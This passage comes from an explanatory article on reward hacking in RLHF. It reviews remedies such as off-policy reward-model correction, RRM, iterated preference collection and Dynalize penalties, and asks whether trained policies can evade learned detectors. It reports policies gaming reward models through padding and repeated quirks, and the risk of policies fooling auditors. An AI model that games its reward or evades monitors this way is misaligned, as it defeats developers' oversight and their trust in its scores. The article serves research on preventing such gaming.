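The judges also shared a bias toward long answers. The policy's answers averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 after training with a single judge, depending on the judge. Two judges that both favor long answers will not disagree about them, so the filter lets padding through. An explicit length penalty cut the average with GPT-4o mini from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and slightly raised the score, but it required knowing about the bias. Liu, Harrington and colleagues say that biases common to all the judges remain, and that the filter may discard cases in which one judge correctly detects a safety problem that the other misses.

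### Reweighting old comparisons

Other remedies try to give the reward model better information about the responses the policy now writes. Ackermann and colleagues proposed Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling because even unlimited preference data from the starting policy may not be enough. The method trains the policy for 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model on the old comparisons with more weight on pairs that the current policy is more likely to write, and repeats this once or twice.

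In tests with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, a policy based on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries of Reddit posts 62.9% of the time with standard training and 73.6% with three rounds of the new method. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rates were 64.9% and 79.8%. On a chat task, the improvement was only about three points.

The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the start of the current round instead of from the original reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change separately in single runs on the summary task.

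| Training | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with parts of the optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| Original reward model, new starting point for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the starting point of the KL penalty, without changing the reward model, accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Standard training varied by 2.7 points (one standard deviation) between seeds in the main experiment, so the difference between 67.5% and 68.6% could easily be chance. Only the third round gives much evidence that reweighting itself helps.

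The reweighting in the language experiments was also extremely mild. Exact weights vary so widely that a few pairs would dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that the new policy is a million times more likely to write then gets only about 1.4% more weight. Powers up to 0.03 also beat standard training, but even 0.03 reduces a ratio of a million to 1.5.

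Reweighting can only emphasize comparisons already in the data. In the earlier example with two features, no pair contained repeated text, so the reward model's weight on repetition keeps its initial value however the pairs are reweighted. Moving the starting point of the KL penalty also lets the policy move further in total, which weakens the protection against improbable text.

### Rejected responses from other prompts

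RRM, a method that Tianqi Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, creates new comparisons without extra labelling. It pairs a response that annotators preferred for one prompt with a rejected response taken from a different prompt. This supplies some of the variation that ordinary pairs lack. In the earlier example where French prompts came only with French answers, such a pair could contain an English answer to a French question, and the reward model could learn to score it lower.

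The pairs may also weaken surface biases, such as a reward model's association of lists with quality. Both responses come from the same collection, so long text, lists and bold formatting should be about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, and only relevance to the prompt predicts the label.

Bukharin and colleagues found RRM effective for training reward models. They also tested it as an attack, apparently by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, and it fooled an ordinary reward model on none of 128 prompts. That model could already recognize irrelevant answers, so any benefit from RRM training probably comes from weakening surface biases.

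Every rejected response in RRM is normal text from the same dataset, so RRM does not cover responses such as a phrase repeated forty times, strings of code fragments or a bare "Thought Process:". To cover these, someone has to write or find examples, as Zhao and colleagues did when they retrained judges on truncated answers.

### New preferences for each new policy

The most direct way to cover a policy's new responses is to have people compare the current policy's outputs before each new round of training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this for an early assistant because their reward model was unreliable on high-scoring responses, for which it had little data. Meta also collected preferences in repeated rounds for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023.

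In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the effect of repeating RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds added labelled pairs for 1,000 prompts, and most settings used eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. Training the reward model on all the data collected so far worked best. That model had four times as much data as the first one, which may explain some of the gain. Newer data also helped in itself, since a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts did much better than the first one with the same number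 of labels.

The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every setting. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which can reveal differences that averages hide. In each round, the two distributions grew closer as the policy moved towards responses like those in the latest data, then separated again as it moved beyond them. Each new round of labels amounts to a new audit set, and the policy can still move to responses outside it.

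Fresh data did not always correct a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the original one, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting each time was more reliable but discarded what the policy had learned. The models are tiny, and the very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001) makes overoptimization more likely, so the experiment is better evidence of the pattern than of how many rounds a commercial model would need.

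New labels also repeat whatever errors the labellers make. For example, more thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks would probably not have corrected OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Developers have moved away from preference data where they can. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe program checks as the standard reward for mathematics and code. For open-ended tasks, they note the growing use of AI judges with written criteria, including at DeepSeek. These criteria reward only what their writers thought to include, so Baldo and colleagues still want to use preference models.

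### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues try to update the audit during training without collecting new labels. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the original reward model and subtracts 0.5 points for each bad habit on a list that a response shows. The list starts empty. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time, and each needs evidence from responses to at least two prompts. A smaller AI judge then checks every new response against the list. A penalty leaves the list when the sampled responses stop triggering it.

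They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. The table compares benchmark scores with those from ordinary training against the same reward model. "Late in training" means the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Training | Best score | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
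| Counselling (MindEval) | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

After ordinary training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic" whatever the prompt. As with OpenAI's goblins, the problem is how often the habit appears, which Dynalize can detect because its language model reads 32 responses together. Habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. When the model wrote stories, the share of its reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

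Dynalize can find only habits that are already fairly common. If 1% of responses have a certain habit, a sample of 32 contains at least two such responses about 4% of the time, and the 40 samples in a run give roughly an 80% chance of finding the habit. If one response in 1,000 has it, the chance over the whole run is about 2%. OpenAI's models may have mentioned goblins less often than that when the habit began.

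In the most informative experiment, Baldo and colleagues turned the discoveries into training data. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling runs, each with a penalty-triggering response on the rejected side, and added them to the reward model's original 30,000 or so. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy against the new reward model, the score from that model kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell, as before. Dynalize found mostly different habits in this run than in the earlier ones.

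This supports the view that added negative examples repair the flaws somebody found and leave others in place. It also fits with Bukharin and colleagues' finding that retraining on adversarial responses prolonged useful training, but not indefinitely. However, the design of the new pairs may have made the outcome worse. The preferred responses had to score in the old reward model's top quarter, so the new model also learned from its predecessor's unlisted biases. The experiment covers one task and uses private data.

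### Whether a policy can fool the detector

Most of these remedies depend on another learned model, such as a predictor, a second judge or a model that looks for bad habits. A policy in training could learn to get around that model as it gets around the reward model. Three results support this worry. In the counselling experiment, the retrained reward model had seen thousands of examples of the old exploits, and the policy still found new ones. Every judge in *Judging the Judges* accepted the padding. Tamber and colleagues' search still fooled their reward models after retraining.

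Other evidence suggests that a detector can keep working, at least for a while. Dynalize's judge checked every response for 200 steps, and the policy did not learn to satisfy the judge while its quality fell. The judge's counts of bad habits would be poor evidence of this, since a policy that learned to evade the judge would also have low counts. The benchmark scores are better evidence because a separate grader, Kimi K3, also scored Dynalize higher late in the counselling run, by 4.05 to 3.59. Some common habits persisted at low rates, but replies from the Dynalize policy showed fewer than two listed habits each on average, compared with more than four after ordinary training.

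Beigi and colleagues trained a classifier, the Auditor, to detect exploits from the reward model's internal activations while a Hacker policy changed its exploits to evade detection. In ordinary training afterwards, the Auditor lowered the reward for responses it classified as likely exploits. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped to suppress others. This result is encouraging, but only for exploits that resemble the three familiar kinds they studied.

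Caution has not had a comparable test, because its main experiments only involve choosing among finished responses. A policy trained against the adjusted score could learn to produce text that scores highly and that the predictor also predicts well. The results with larger predictors suggest that such text exists, since those predictors apparently reproduced the activations for some unusual responses. Updating the predictor on the policy's new responses might not help, because the predictor would learn to treat the exploits as ordinary.
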